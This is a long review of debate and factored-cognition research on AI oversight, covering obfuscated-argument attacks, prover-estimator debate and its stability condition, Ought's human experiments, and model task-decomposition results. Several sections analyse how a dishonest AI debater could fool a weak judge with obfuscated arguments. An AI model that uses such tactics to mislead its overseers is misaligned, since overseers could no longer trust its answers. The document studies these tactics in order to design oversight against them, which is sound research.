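Together these two claims imply F, which is false, so exactly one of them must be false. If A is true, the second claim is false, and if A is false, the first is. Bob knows that F is false but doesn't know whether A is true, so he can't tell which claim to dispute. Alice can then defend each claim in the same way, with new statements she is unsure about. After ten levels she has 1,024 claims, of which exactly one is false, and she doesn't know which either.

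With the invoices, Bob could find the false figure by adding up each half. He has no such test here, so whatever he disputes, Alice will most likely end up defending something true.

Factoring large numbers gives a more concrete example. RSA-2048 is the product of two primes, and finding them is far beyond ordinary computing power, but a quick test can show that the number isn't prime. The honest debater describes the test and proves that it works. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no factors below some value X and none above it, choosing X so that the two halves of the claim are equally likely to be false. The honest debater can't tell which half to dispute without knowing something about where the factors are, and would have to find them if the debate ran for enough rounds.

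The honest debater has a sound argument of her own in this example, but the dishonest debater can claim that it also contains a mistake he can't locate. A judge who trusts any long argument until someone finds a flaw will accept obfuscated arguments, while one who rejects long arguments because they might contain a hidden flaw will reject honest ones too. This dilemma arises even if the judge evaluates every individual step correctly.

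Barnes and Christiano don't think RSA-2048 would cause trouble in practice, because the judge could learn that proving the test correct is much easier than searching for factors. The physics arguments worried them more. They built dishonest argument trees for problems about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string, and saw no easy way to find the mistakes except by checking every step. The honest arguments were also long. In partial trees they drew for comparison, about 30 steps covered less than half of each argument. The honest and dishonest debaters might give probabilities of 100 and 96 per cent for the same step, and the judge would often have had to be at least 99 per cent sure to favour the honest side.

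As far as the researchers could tell, they could construct such arguments for every physics question they were studying. They don't report how often these arguments led judges to choose the wrong answer. When a reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws, the team replied that they hadn't tested this systematically. The experiments therefore give good reason to think that obfuscation is possible outside cryptography, but they don't show how often it would succeed.

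Another reader suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the opponent's argument was obfuscated, but it is unclear how the debater would convince the judge. Someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach will get messy and another will be clean, without being able to give a layperson a reason to believe it.

The weak version isn't enough for debate, as obfuscated arguments show. It guarantees that a tree for a wrong answer contains a bad step, but not that anyone can find that step. Demski's premise has the same gap, since "step 713 is false" is a defeater but may be too hard to discover.

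Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate would reveal anything an AI system knows, as long as some argument for it, of any length, has steps that people can understand. They identify this condition with the factored cognition hypothesis. After the experiments, they thought that debate could be trusted only when the argument is small enough to search for flaws, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong. In complexity terms, limiting debaters to polynomial time reduces the problems debate can solve from PSPACE or NEXP to MA, which is roughly the set of problems with proofs of manageable length that a checker, who may make random choices, can verify.

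Amplification has a similar problem. A person might split a question into subquestions that the AI assistant can't answer reliably, and this decomposition would look much like a good one. The only sure way to tell the difference might be to work through the entire tree of subquestions.

### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed doubly-efficient debate, their 2023 set of rules, for debaters with realistic computing power. In their example, an AI system drafts contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions but careful human review of every draft would be too expensive. One debater produces the contract with all the reasoning needed to justify it, the other looks for an error, and a person checks only the part in dispute.

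The honest debater does not need to do much more work than solving the problem takes. Under one version of the rules, if a computation takes T steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to T log T. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the computation is. The honest debater can win even if the opponent has unlimited computing power.

These rules prevent obfuscation because Alice must show the work behind any large result. To argue that RSA-2048 has no factors, she would have to write out a check of every possible factor, which she can't do. If she writes out something shorter, Bob can go through it line by line. The person still judges only one step, but the whole argument must exist in a form that a person could have checked.

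That requirement rules out many of the cases people wanted debate for. An AI system may reach an answer in a few steps using concepts it has learned, while an explanation in human terms would take vastly more. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post from June 2024, points out that the human-readable version could be too long for the system to write even when its own version is short. The debaters would then need to expand only the parts they disagree about, as in the original form of debate, but leaving the rest unwritten makes obfuscation possible again.

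### Estimating instead of pointing

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, tried to keep the benefit of expanding only part of the tree by changing Bob's task. Bob, now called the estimator, says how likely each claim made by Alice, the prover, is to be true. He no longer has to say which claim is false.

A debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers yes or no to the original question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
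2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the question into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. A fixed rule works out what these new probabilities imply about the original question. If they disagree with Bob's earlier estimate in the direction that Alice predicted, she gains points from him. If they disagree in the other direction, she loses points.
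5. Alice picks a subclaim, and they repeat the process from the second step.
6. At the bottom of the tree, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

Suppose Alice offers 100 subclaims that must all be true for her answer to be right. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Under the older rules, Bob would have to pick the false one, with a one in 100 chance of success. Under the newer rules, he can say that exactly one subclaim is false and that each has a 1 per cent chance of being the one. His estimates are consistent, because they imply that Alice's answer is wrong, as he said at the start. If Alice picks a true subclaim, his 99 per cent estimate that it is true is off by only one percentage point, so she can't gain much by attacking it.

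Bob can do well without knowing the truth, as long as Alice can't predict the errors in his estimates. Suppose it rains on 30 per cent of days and a weather forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of rain every day. The forecaster may know very little about tomorrow, but someone can profit by betting against the forecast only if they can tell which days are more or less likely to have rain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that there is always a version of Bob with estimates good enough to stop Alice from gaining much by lying, and that he needs only moderately more computing power than she does.

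The problem arises when Alice is honest and all 100 subclaims are true, but a dishonest Bob gives the same estimates as before. His claim that Alice is wrong is again consistent with his claim that one of the subclaims is false, and each estimate is again off by only one percentage point. Alice knows that every subclaim is true, but she can expose only one small error at a time. The rules can't treat Bob's answers differently in the two cases, so they favour him in both. An honest Alice must therefore find an argument that doesn't depend on 100 separate claims all being true.

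### The stability condition

The condition on Alice's argument is called stability. Suppose Bob may change the probability of each subclaim by at most a small amount ε. The decomposition is stable with parameter ρ if these changes alter the answer to the original question with probability at most ρ × ε. With 100 subclaims that must all be true, changing each by 1 per cent is enough to make the conclusion certainly false, so ρ is 100. In Li and colleagues' example, where two thirds of the published papers support a claim, ρ is only 4.

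The main theorem has two parts. The first concerns an honest Alice. Suppose she can answer every subclaim that might come up, and her decomposition is stable at every level. She can then expect a score of at least

1 / ρ^(d+1),

where d is the number of levels, however much computing power Bob has. To make this possible, the points at stake grow by a factor of ρ from one round to the next. Bob may gain a little in the early rounds by giving false estimates, but he eventually has to contradict himself or face a human judgement, and by then Alice can win back more than she lost.

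The second part concerns a dishonest Alice, and it doesn't require stability. If she answers a fraction f of the questions correctly, Bob can keep her average score down to

f / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is an error that he can make smaller by using more computing power. If η is small enough, Alice does best by answering correctly almost every time. When no stable argument is available, she gets a low score even for a correct answer, so the method becomes less useful but doesn't start to reward lies. Developers could also notice the failure, because her average score would fall below a known threshold.

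These guarantees apply to an average over many questions and don't ensure that a particular debate ends correctly. Bob's strategy depends on Alice's, so the authors recommend updating Bob several times in training for each update to Alice. They prove that a good enough Bob exists by constructing him with a procedure that needs the true answers, so nobody could run it in practice. The proof doesn't establish whether ordinary training would find such a Bob.

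Debate can also require a lot of computation and training. The bound on the size of Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step. For ten subclaims, that factor alone is about a billion, so each step would have to involve only a few. Developers would also need on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful training signal, where d is the number of levels. With a ρ of 4 and ten levels, that is about a million debates. A complete search could take far more computation, but the saving depends on arguments being both stable and shallow.

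Brown-Cohen and Irving announced the new rules in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (June 2025). The original proof contained an error in the definition of stability, which used the probability of each subclaim given the others. Three researchers who later joined the project fixed the error by using the probability of each subclaim on its own, and the revised paper appeared in July 2026.

### What stability demands of a decomposition

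A stable decomposition needs spare evidence at every level. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI system, Alice, that has written a large piece of software. Bob may not be able to find a bug, but he can often tell where bugs are likely and ask for tests. Alice has to supply enough tests that the case for her code remains strong even if Bob doubts any one of them. If her code fails in a way neither can locate, Bob can assign low probabilities to her claims, and she won't be able to show which of his estimates are unreasonable.

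Mathematical proofs are the clearest example of arguments without this property, because one false lemma can invalidate the result. The total of 1,024 invoices also lacks it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that arguments may divide into parts that depend on exact steps and parts that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence. Debaters could write machine-checkable proofs for the exact parts and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

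Many practical arguments mix the two. The case for a bridge design might rest on hundreds of soil samples, a few of which could be wrong without changing the conclusion, and on one assumption about how the ground behaves when it floods. More soil samples won't make up for a mistake in that assumption. Alice would need independent support for it, which may not exist.

The question of whether the supplier made up its invoices raises a different difficulty. The auditor has enough evidence that losing any one suspicious sign probably wouldn't change the conclusion, but can't state the fixed rule for combining subclaims that prover-estimator debate needs. Stability protects an argument against errors in its subclaims but doesn't provide that rule.

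*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what developers would have to establish to argue that an AI system trained by debate is safe. One requirement is that debaters can't win with obfuscated arguments. The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate to meet this requirement, so the safety case also depends on the stability condition.

### Attempts in 2026 to go further

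In October 2026, Li and colleagues removed several weaknesses of prover-estimator debate, but their version still requires stability. They showed that stability is the same as fractional block sensitivity, a quantity already known in complexity theory. Instead of giving estimates, Bob now picks subclaims at random, with odds that reflect how much the conclusion depends on each one. Their guarantee applies to every individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

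Li and colleagues also looked at a related 2026 result by Chen and colleagues, which uses a single AI system with no opponent. One of its two versions works when a computation would give the same output even if a small fraction of the human judgements were wrong. Li and colleagues show that this is a special case of the robustness their own rules require. The other version assumes that the answers to different questions follow a precise algebraic pattern, which would be strange to expect of human judgement.

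Li and colleagues' proof that no debate rules can do substantially better depends on treating the judge as a black box, which debaters can question but can't look inside. Some of the most powerful results about checking computations rely on access to the checker's code, which nobody has for human judgement. Li and colleagues suggest that a looser assumption about human judgement might still help. They also ask whether Bob could exploit the limits on Alice's computing power, since she can't find the flaw in an obfuscated argument any more easily than he can.

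Neither paper measures how often real arguments are stable enough for either set of rules. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave this to future work, both for mathematically defined problems and for debates about messier questions.

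## Ought's experiments with human participants

The theorems about debate assume that a question already has a decomposition tree. In 2018 and 2019, Ought studied how well people can break questions down in practice. Language models could not yet do the work, so people stood in for the AI systems, and Ought limited how much some of them could read. In Latent Space's *Supervise the Process of AI Research*, a podcast interview from April 2024, Andreas Stuhlmüller said that Ought could have run the same experiments on models if good enough ones had existed in 2017.

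By July 2018, Ought had tried only informal tests in which one person split up a question and then worked on all the pieces. That person remembers the whole question while answering each part, which makes the task much easier. Ought wanted to know how much harder the task becomes when each piece goes to someone who has seen nothing else, and planned to run its first experiments with several participants within two months.

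### Programming in ten-minute turns

In the relay experiment, which Ben Goldhaber ran for Ought from September to November 2018, players worked on a problem one after another for ten minutes each, without having to split it into subquestions. Each player handed on a shared document of notes and any code they had written to the next player, who had seen none of the earlier work until then. A relay ended when someone computed the right answer.

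The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require some mathematics and a working program. One of the simpler ones is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Ought estimated that one of its players, working alone, would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

In all, 103 programmers volunteered. They started 40 problems, and 25 of these had chains of more than five people. After 48 hours of work, they had solved four.

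The researcher John Wentworth later took this as evidence that dividing up problems works badly, but many of the relays stopped before anyone could reasonably have expected an answer. Forty-eight hours spread over 40 problems averages 72 minutes each, or about seven turns. That is within the range that one person would need without interruptions, and Ought expected the relay to be a good deal slower because every player had to start by reading. One problem took 41 turns, or nearly seven hours, which left an average of about an hour for each of the other 39. The 15 problems with short chains got 50 minutes at most.

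Nobody gave the same problems to similar programmers working alone, so there is no proper comparison. Ought reported that skill varied widely and that some participants could not have solved the problems under any conditions. Goldhaber, looking back, couldn't tell whether the difficulty came from the choice of problems, the mix of people or the software.

The individual chains are more informative than the total. On a problem called Prize Strings, players built quickly on each other's work and got the right answer. Thirteen attempts at A Scoop of Blancmange produced an answer that was off by 0.00000001, which still counted as unsolved. The 41-person chain worked on Pandigital Step Numbers, a problem about numbers that contain every digit. Its program tracked which digits a number had used, but one line wrongly recorded the first digit as unused. The players made substantial progress, but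 the bug was still there when the last player finished, and it probably kept them from getting the right answer. By then the program was too long and complicated for anyone to find the mistake in ten minutes.

One participant said that joining a chain late sometimes meant spending the whole turn reading a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried, with no obvious next step. The best turns were those in which an earlier player had left a small, self-contained job. For example, the program for one problem needed a fast way to test whether a number was prime, which the participant could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem.

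Players gradually learned to help whoever came next by labelling their notes and crossing out dead ends. Ought thought it also helped to spend part of a turn planning the next one, to write tests for each part of the program, and to keep a list of tasks showing which were ready to start. Players usually took several turns to get used to this because they were tempted to make as much progress as possible on the problem itself. Ought considered these habits sensible but didn't think it had learned anything substantial about how best to divide up a problem.

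The relay tests the strong version of the factored cognition hypothesis, because the players had to find useful pieces of work themselves, but the test is only rough. Each player could read the original problem, whereas someone deep inside HCH would see only a single subquestion. But HCH has practically unlimited labour, and people in a tree do not have to read a long history of other people's attempts. A relay could therefore fail on a problem that a tree would solve, or the reverse.

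The experiment is even further from debate, because no player had an opponent. The players failed to find the bug, which in debate is the debaters' job. If two AI systems had argued about whether the 41-person program gave the right answer, the one arguing that it did not would have had a strong reason to look for the faulty line and no ten-minute limit. Once it had pointed to the line, a judge who could program might have confirmed the mistake in a single turn.

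### Reading questions split between strangers

At about the same time, Ought ran a stricter experiment with Mosaic, a web app that arranged the work in a tree. Over two months, Ought held seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In all but one session, participants answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university admissions test. Each participant saw one workspace at a time, usually for no more than 90 seconds.

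A question that one person could answer in five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, about twelve times as long. At that ratio, a Project Euler problem would need between 4 and 18 hours of relay. The tasks are too different for this to be a reliable estimate, but it shows that little could be expected from 72 minutes.

Because each session lasted only an hour, participants finished few of the questions they attempted. Ought was confident that they could learn to answer such questions reliably with more practice and more time per question. It tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and doubted that the sessions had reached the most difficult part. The sessions tested the strong version more directly than the relay did, because participants had to think of subquestions and combine the answers. They are still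 weak evidence for it, because Ought only predicted that people would succeed with more time.

Ought changed its method over time. The 90-second limit forced people to break up the work, but it also made them frantic, which may have made the task unnecessarily hard. Ought began to favour limits on how much people could read and write, such as 400 characters in and out of each workspace. It also introduced "oracles", people who knew the full background and had unlimited time. An oracle answered any subquestion that participants could obviously have broken down further, so that participants could spend their time on subquestions where this was in doubt.

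Stuhlmüller explained that the experiments up to this point were meant to improve the set-up, and that the results mattered less. The format changed from week to week. He thought it would have been a mistake to stop at any stage and run a larger version, because people can easily do a lot of work that is irrelevant to the question they want to answer.

### From producing answers to checking them

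In March 2019, Ought switched from factored generation to factored evaluation. Participants now chose the better of two existing answers instead of producing an answer together. For example, if the task was to list the nouns in a sentence, they would decide which of two proposed lists was better.

Ought gave several reasons for the change. Some experts and machine learning systems can already produce good answers without splitting up the question, and it would be wasteful to reproduce that ability with a huge tree of small steps. But people lack a way to tell whether those answers are good. Checking an answer is also often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku.

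Another reason came from the experiments, where answering any interesting question from scratch needed an extremely large tree. Oracles could handle most of the branches, but someone then had to decide which branches were worth exploring in full. If Ought gave that choice to an adversary who won by finding a branch where decomposition failed, the experiment would already be close to factored evaluation, and also to debate, in which the opponent chooses the branch.

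The last reason concerned training. An AI system that learns by imitation needs examples to copy, and factored generation supplies them. But if the system can't copy them exactly, its developers need a way to tell which imperfect attempts are better. Factored evaluation provides this by scoring answers. In Stuhlmüller's terms, the experiments had moved from amplification with imitation to amplification with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

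The new experiments used album reviews from the music magazine Pitchfork. A judge had to decide what a reviewer thought of an album but could read no more than 650 characters of the review. Two experts had read all of it. One gave an honest answer, and the other tried to trick the judge with a plausible wrong one. The judge could ask up to six questions before choosing. The experts could lie about almost anything except what the review's text said and where a passage appeared in it.

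Each question from the judge started a new contest. Both experts answered it, and a different judge, who also had a 650-character limit, had to decide which answer was honest. That judge could ask more questions, which went to other judges. Eventually, a judge had to choose without asking any questions.

This experiment resembled debate much more than the relay did, because it had rival answers, capable experts and a weak judge. The main difference from debate was that the judging was split up. Each Pitchfork judge saw one question and the answers to its subquestions, and nobody followed the whole argument. The judges also had to work out what to ask, so the experiment tested more than the weak version of the hypothesis.

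Paul Christiano and William Saunders suggested a way round that last difficulty. The judge could always start by asking the experts how to choose between the two answers, and then follow the procedure they recommend. The honest expert would do the hard work of deciding how to break down the question. The malicious expert would presumably suggest a bad procedure, but judges may be able to recognise a good plan they couldn't have come up with. Other participants proposed asking each expert for a complete argument at the start, or asking how likely each answer was to be right and which parts of it were likely to mislead. Ought found all these suggestions promising, but none was enough on its own.

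By October 2019, more than 60 people were working on the experiments for a combined total of over 150 hours a week, about three times the total for the relay. Ought had hoped that good strategies would appear as people competed to win. Participants developed tactics, but many of these worked only under the game's particular rules or only for album reviews. Ought concluded that a few people, preferably with some background in logic and probability, needed to work on strategy full time.

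The trees again grew very large. In an extreme case, 22 people completed 195 assignments on 42 subquestions over more than two months and still had not answered the top-level question. In response, Ought introduced a version called Most Interesting Branch, in which the two experts agreed to explore a single path through the tree, as in debate, and to accept each other's answers everywhere else.

Skilled participants still made careless mistakes, and one mistake could let the malicious expert win. Ought planned to give each task to several people and combine their votes. That October, Ought concluded overall that it hadn't yet shown that factored evaluation worked reliably on these reviews. It decided to have its own staff design the strategies from then on and to begin with much smaller trees.

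### One step of an argument about a film

Ought published the results of the next experiment in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. The aim was to learn whether amplification, debate and related approaches were viable (Evans, 2020, *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*).

An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and made a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90 per cent sure whether the claim was true or false, and then wrote an argument for it even if it was false. A second expert looked for quotes from the review that would undermine each step of the argument.

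Ought prepared three versions of each argument. At depth 0, participants saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotes that supported it and the second expert's rebuttal quotes. At depth 2, the claim rested on several subclaims, each with quotes for and against it. One participant might see a single subclaim with its quotes and say how likely it was to be true. Another would see the main claim with all the subclaims and say how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. Neither saw the review or the rest of the argument.

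Of the 49 arguments in the main analysis, 24 were for true claims and 25 were for false ones. At depth 2 they had about four steps each. Ought collected 2,722 judgments across the three depths, with at least four participants for every step.

To turn these judgments into a verdict, Ought first combined the ratings for each step by taking a percentile. If four people rate a step 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent likely, for example, the 25th percentile is 17.5 per cent. A step passes if its percentile is above a chosen threshold, and the whole claim counts as true only if every step passes. The experiment is evidence about the weak version of the hypothesis, because an expert had already found the tree and the participants only had to check it.

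Ought cared most about precision, the share of accepted claims that were true. For each depth, it looked for the percentile and threshold that gave the highest recall, the share of true claims accepted, while keeping precision above 80 per cent. The first three rows of this table show the results, and the other rows show results at depth 2 with different settings. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that were right.

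| Depth | Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72nd | 59% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 30th | 69% | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1st | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

With the best settings at depth 2, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones, so 34 of its 49 verdicts were correct. Calling every claim false would have given 25 correct verdicts.

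The researchers chose both settings after seeing the data, then measured performance on the same 49 arguments. The depth 0 results give a rough idea of how much this choice alone can improve measured performance. Participants at depth 0 had no evidence, and their median rating was 50 per cent for both true and false claims. When they had to choose between true and false, they were right about only 20 of 51 claims. The best settings still gave perfect precision, because they accepted only two claims, both of which happened to be true.

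The settings for depth 2 are also extreme. Each argument received about 32 ratings, so the 1st percentile is almost the same as the lowest rating, and practically any single rating below 23 per cent could make the method reject the claim. With less extreme settings, accuracy dropped to between 0.55 and 0.59, and two out of five claims that the method accepted were false. Participants disagreed so much about individual steps that the result depended heavily on how Ought combined their ratings.

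Ought's figures are slightly inconsistent. The verdicts at depths 0 and 1 add up to 51 arguments, although Ought said it had limited the analysis to the 49 with enough ratings. At the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 per cent, precision and recall imply that the method accepted eight false claims, but Ought counts nine in its discussion of the errors. These differences are too small to change the conclusions.

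A more serious problem is that depth 2 was hardly better than depth 1. An argument of depth 1 has only one step, so the work of checking it isn't divided. Comparing depth 1 with depth 0 therefore shows only that people judge a claim better when they can see some evidence. To support factored cognition, the experiment needed to show that splitting the argument into several steps helped further. Verdicts were correct in 33 of 51 cases at depth 1 and 34 of 49 at depth 2, and Ought said that its results didn't show whether the two differed significantly. Some participants at depth 2 could also read more text, since subclaims could be up to 400 characters long and quotes at depth 1 only 200.

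The best evidence for the method comes from the weakest steps. When each step was scored by the 25th percentile of its ratings, nine of the arguments for false claims contained a step below 25 per cent, compared with one of the arguments for true claims. So people who saw one step in isolation sometimes found where a bad argument went wrong, but in the other 16 arguments for false claims, no step scored that low.

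### Where the judges went wrong

To study the errors, Ought used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 per cent. It examined the nine false claims that passed and the twelve true claims that failed.

One of the false claims was that a film "features a group of high-school activists". The supporting quotes described the activists as "rich kids angry at their parents" and called the film "a movie about slumming brats". The reviewer was using "kids" and "brats" as insults for immature adults. Several remarks elsewhere in the review made this clear, including one about a character who had graduated from college. But a rebuttal could contain only 200 characters of quotation, and it was hard to fit the relevant remarks within that limit.

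Ought described this pattern with probabilities. Let S be the false claim, q the supporting quote and t the full text of the review. Then

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

The claim looks likely to someone who has read only the quote and very unlikely to someone who has read the whole review. Sometimes a slightly longer quote, of perhaps 300 characters, would have corrected the impression. In other cases, the necessary context was spread over a review of about 5,000 characters.

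Another false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached audiences around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and its criticism of Chinese Communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. In fact, the reviewer was excited that people would see the film's artistic treatment of history. The subclaims seem to add up to the main claim, but none of them was that the politics was the reason for the excitement.

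The participants missed this gap, and the second expert could not point it out, because a rebuttal had to be a quote from the review and the review contained no statement that the argument had left something out. Ought found that missing evidence contributed to eight of the nine errors of this kind. It also blamed the complexity of individual steps in eight of the nine. Although the steps were small, participants had to weigh fine differences in wording and work out how a rebuttal affected the evidence.

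In the second example, participants failed to meet the weak version's condition that a person never approve a wrong answer when the answers beneath it are right. They could assume that all four subclaims were true, and they still approved a conclusion that didn't follow. They might have done better with clearer instructions or smaller steps, so this doesn't show that the condition is impossible to meet. But it does show that a person can fail to meet it even when the argument is about a single film review and every word is familiar.

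Debate would have made both mistakes easier to correct, because an opponent could have told the judge what to look for. For one film, the opponent could have said "these activists are adults, and one has finished college" and quoted the evidence. For the other, the opponent could have said that the reviewer was excited about the art. Ought suggested a similar change, letting rebuttals be claims with their own supporting quotes, but hadn't tried it. The errors are therefore stronger evidence against the quotation rule than against debate.

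The true claims that failed raise a problem that better rebuttals wouldn't solve. One review described a film about a woman named Ruth who puts up with small cruelties until she snaps. She gets stuck in traffic behind a pickup truck that belches black smoke, and a stranger in a bar spoils the plot of the book she is reading. The paragraph as a whole shows that the reviewer likes the film, but no single sentence does. Someone who reads only two or three short quotes from it has little reason to think the review is positive.

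Indirect or ambiguous evidence like this contributed to six of the twelve failures. Ought expected larger trees to help, since they would leave room to discuss such nuances. They may help with a paragraph, which someone could describe scene by scene, but it is less obvious that they would help with the auditor's suspicion about the invoices, which draws on hundreds of other sets of books.

Mistakes by the experts who wrote the arguments contributed to eight of the twelve failures. An argument that fails for this reason gives no evidence about whether a better one exists, so no experiment with one small tree per claim can refute the weak version.

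Larger trees would also be a problem for the weakest-step rule. Suppose each claim rests on three subclaims. A tree of depth 2 then has four steps, but a tree of depth 5, which Ought hoped to reach eventually, has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121. If participants correctly pass each sound step 99 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a completely sound argument of this size would pass only about 30 per cent of the time. A debate over the same tree would follow a single path of five steps, which would all pass about 95 per cent of the time. Debate's advantage shrinks if the opponent can predict which sound steps the judge will wrongly reject and steer towards them.

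The design of the experiment also makes it hard to generalize the results. Ought's employees wrote the claims and arguments, and they knew the purpose of the experiment. They had instructions to choose claims that suited a tree of depth 2, so the sample probably leaves out claims that don't break down well. All the claims stayed close to the text of the review. Some participants rated more than one step of the same argument, although Ought tried to avoid this and excluded ratings from people who said they had seen relevant information elsewhere. Ought described the analysis as exploratory and asked readers to interpret it cautiously.

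### Why the experiments with people ended

The January 2020 report ended with plans for more experiments. Ought wanted to show that accuracy rises with depth, and to move from single reviews to whole collections of books. But Ought had already finished its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019, and spent the following months building Elicit, then a forecasting tool.

Several years later, the researcher Wei Dai commented on Evans's announcement to ask whether it had been the last update. He found the results inconclusive and wanted to know what had happened and what it implied for safety methods that rely on factored cognition. Nobody replied to his comment, but Ought discussed its reasons for ending the experiments elsewhere, and it didn't say that they had shown factored cognition to be unworkable.

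Cost was one consideration, as Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) explained. The organisation wanted to make good reasoning abundant, and human work was too expensive for this. It still expected that AI systems would probably need factored cognition, factored evaluation or debate to become better than people at answering questions that call for judgement. It described all three as "yet unproven", a fair description of their status after the experiments.

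Ought gave its fullest explanation in August 2022, when it answered questions from the public about its work. It said that choosing a suitable task had been about as hard as choosing a mechanism or implementing it correctly. Possible tasks included essays, SAT questions, film reviews and forecasts. When an experiment failed, the researchers often couldn't tell whether the mechanism was at fault or whether a simpler task would have tested it better. Their findings seemed "brittle", depended heavily on assumptions about the task, and were unlikely to hold for the systems that people would eventually use. Ought said that a real product would give it a clearer idea of which tasks mattered.

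Some caution about Ought's 2022 account is sensible, because by then Ought had a product to justify, but the reports from the time of the experiments describe the same trouble. In 2018, Ought couldn't separate the effects of decomposition from differences in programming skill, and in 2020 its main result depended on which percentile it used.

The founders also had personal reasons for the change of direction. In the interview with Latent Space, Jungwon Byun, who joined Ought in 2019, said that she and Stuhlmüller were both "product people at heart". Someone else has to turn published research into something useful, whereas a product could help people directly. Stuhlmüller described Elicit as the natural continuation of the work with human participants, because language models had become good enough to take over the small tasks that people used to do.

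## Experiments in which AI systems divide up the work

Language models can now do millions of the small jobs that Ought gave to volunteers. Researchers have divided work among models on arithmetic, books, puzzles, software and some of the longest proofs in mathematics. Many of the results are impressive, but in most of these experiments a person had already worked out how to split the task, and the factored cognition hypothesis is largely about whether tasks can be split.

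### Early experiments with ready-made steps

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification in 2018 on five small computational tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a 64-point network. A hand-written algorithm stood in for the person, choosing the subquestions and combining the answers. Every subquestion had one exact answer, so little information could be lost by dividing up the work. The system trained by amplification learned almost as quickly as one trained directly on correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. It learned how to split the questions from tens of thousands of examples, whereas direct training took tens of millions of correct answers. Amplification can therefore work when good subquestions are available. Christiano and colleagues said that the experiments gave no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real-world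 tasks.

EleutherAI, a research group, gave the language model GPT-3 nested arithmetic problems such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6. Ten worked examples showed the model how to simplify a problem one operation at a time. At the lowest level of nesting, GPT-3 got 66 per cent of the problems right when it worked in steps and 15 per cent when it had to answer at once. With three levels, the figures were 17 and 2 per cent. The model had access to all its earlier working, so it lost no information between steps, but one wrong step usually made the final answer wrong. At three levels, about 80 per cent of the steps were wrong.

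EleutherAI also tried word problems, in which the model had to supply unstated relations, such as distance equals speed times time. GPT-3 scored between 21 and 22 per cent with or without worked solutions, while guessing among the five options would have scored 20 per cent. EleutherAI suspected that the worked solutions skipped the hardest part, turning the words into the right calculation.

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used a fixed program to cut novels into chunks. A version of GPT-3 summarised each chunk, then summarised the summaries, until only one summary was left. People could judge each summary without reading the whole book. The researchers also gave the model summaries of earlier parts to preserve some context.

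The final summaries matched the quality of human ones for about 5 per cent of books. They often left out important details or missed the broader context. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* abruptly introduces a woman named Laura who has aggressive breast cancer, then moves on to Middle East policy without explaining who she is. A summary of a single chapter might reasonably mention her, but when the model wrote the final summary, it no longer had the text that would have shown why she was there.

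*Iterated Decomposition* (2023), by Reppert and colleagues, describes Ought's own work using models to answer questions about scientific papers. A human developer designed the steps and left the model a few choices. The developer began with a trivial decomposition, compared the results with known correct answers, found the step that had failed and divided it further. Most of the improvement came from helping the model use long texts. Because the method needs known correct answers, a developer could not use it to repair a decomposition for a question that nobody can answer yet.

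### A million moves without a mistake

The Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier tests, leading language models could usually write out the moves for five or six disks, but with more disks their success rate fell to zero.

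In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle with GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model. Each call to the model produced a single move. The prompt contained the strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the new positions, which went into the next prompt.

For every move, the system kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. It threw away answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these tended to come from a model that had become confused. Suppose the model makes a given move correctly with probability p, and all its mistakes are the same wrong move. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the chance of making all s moves correctly is

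(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s).

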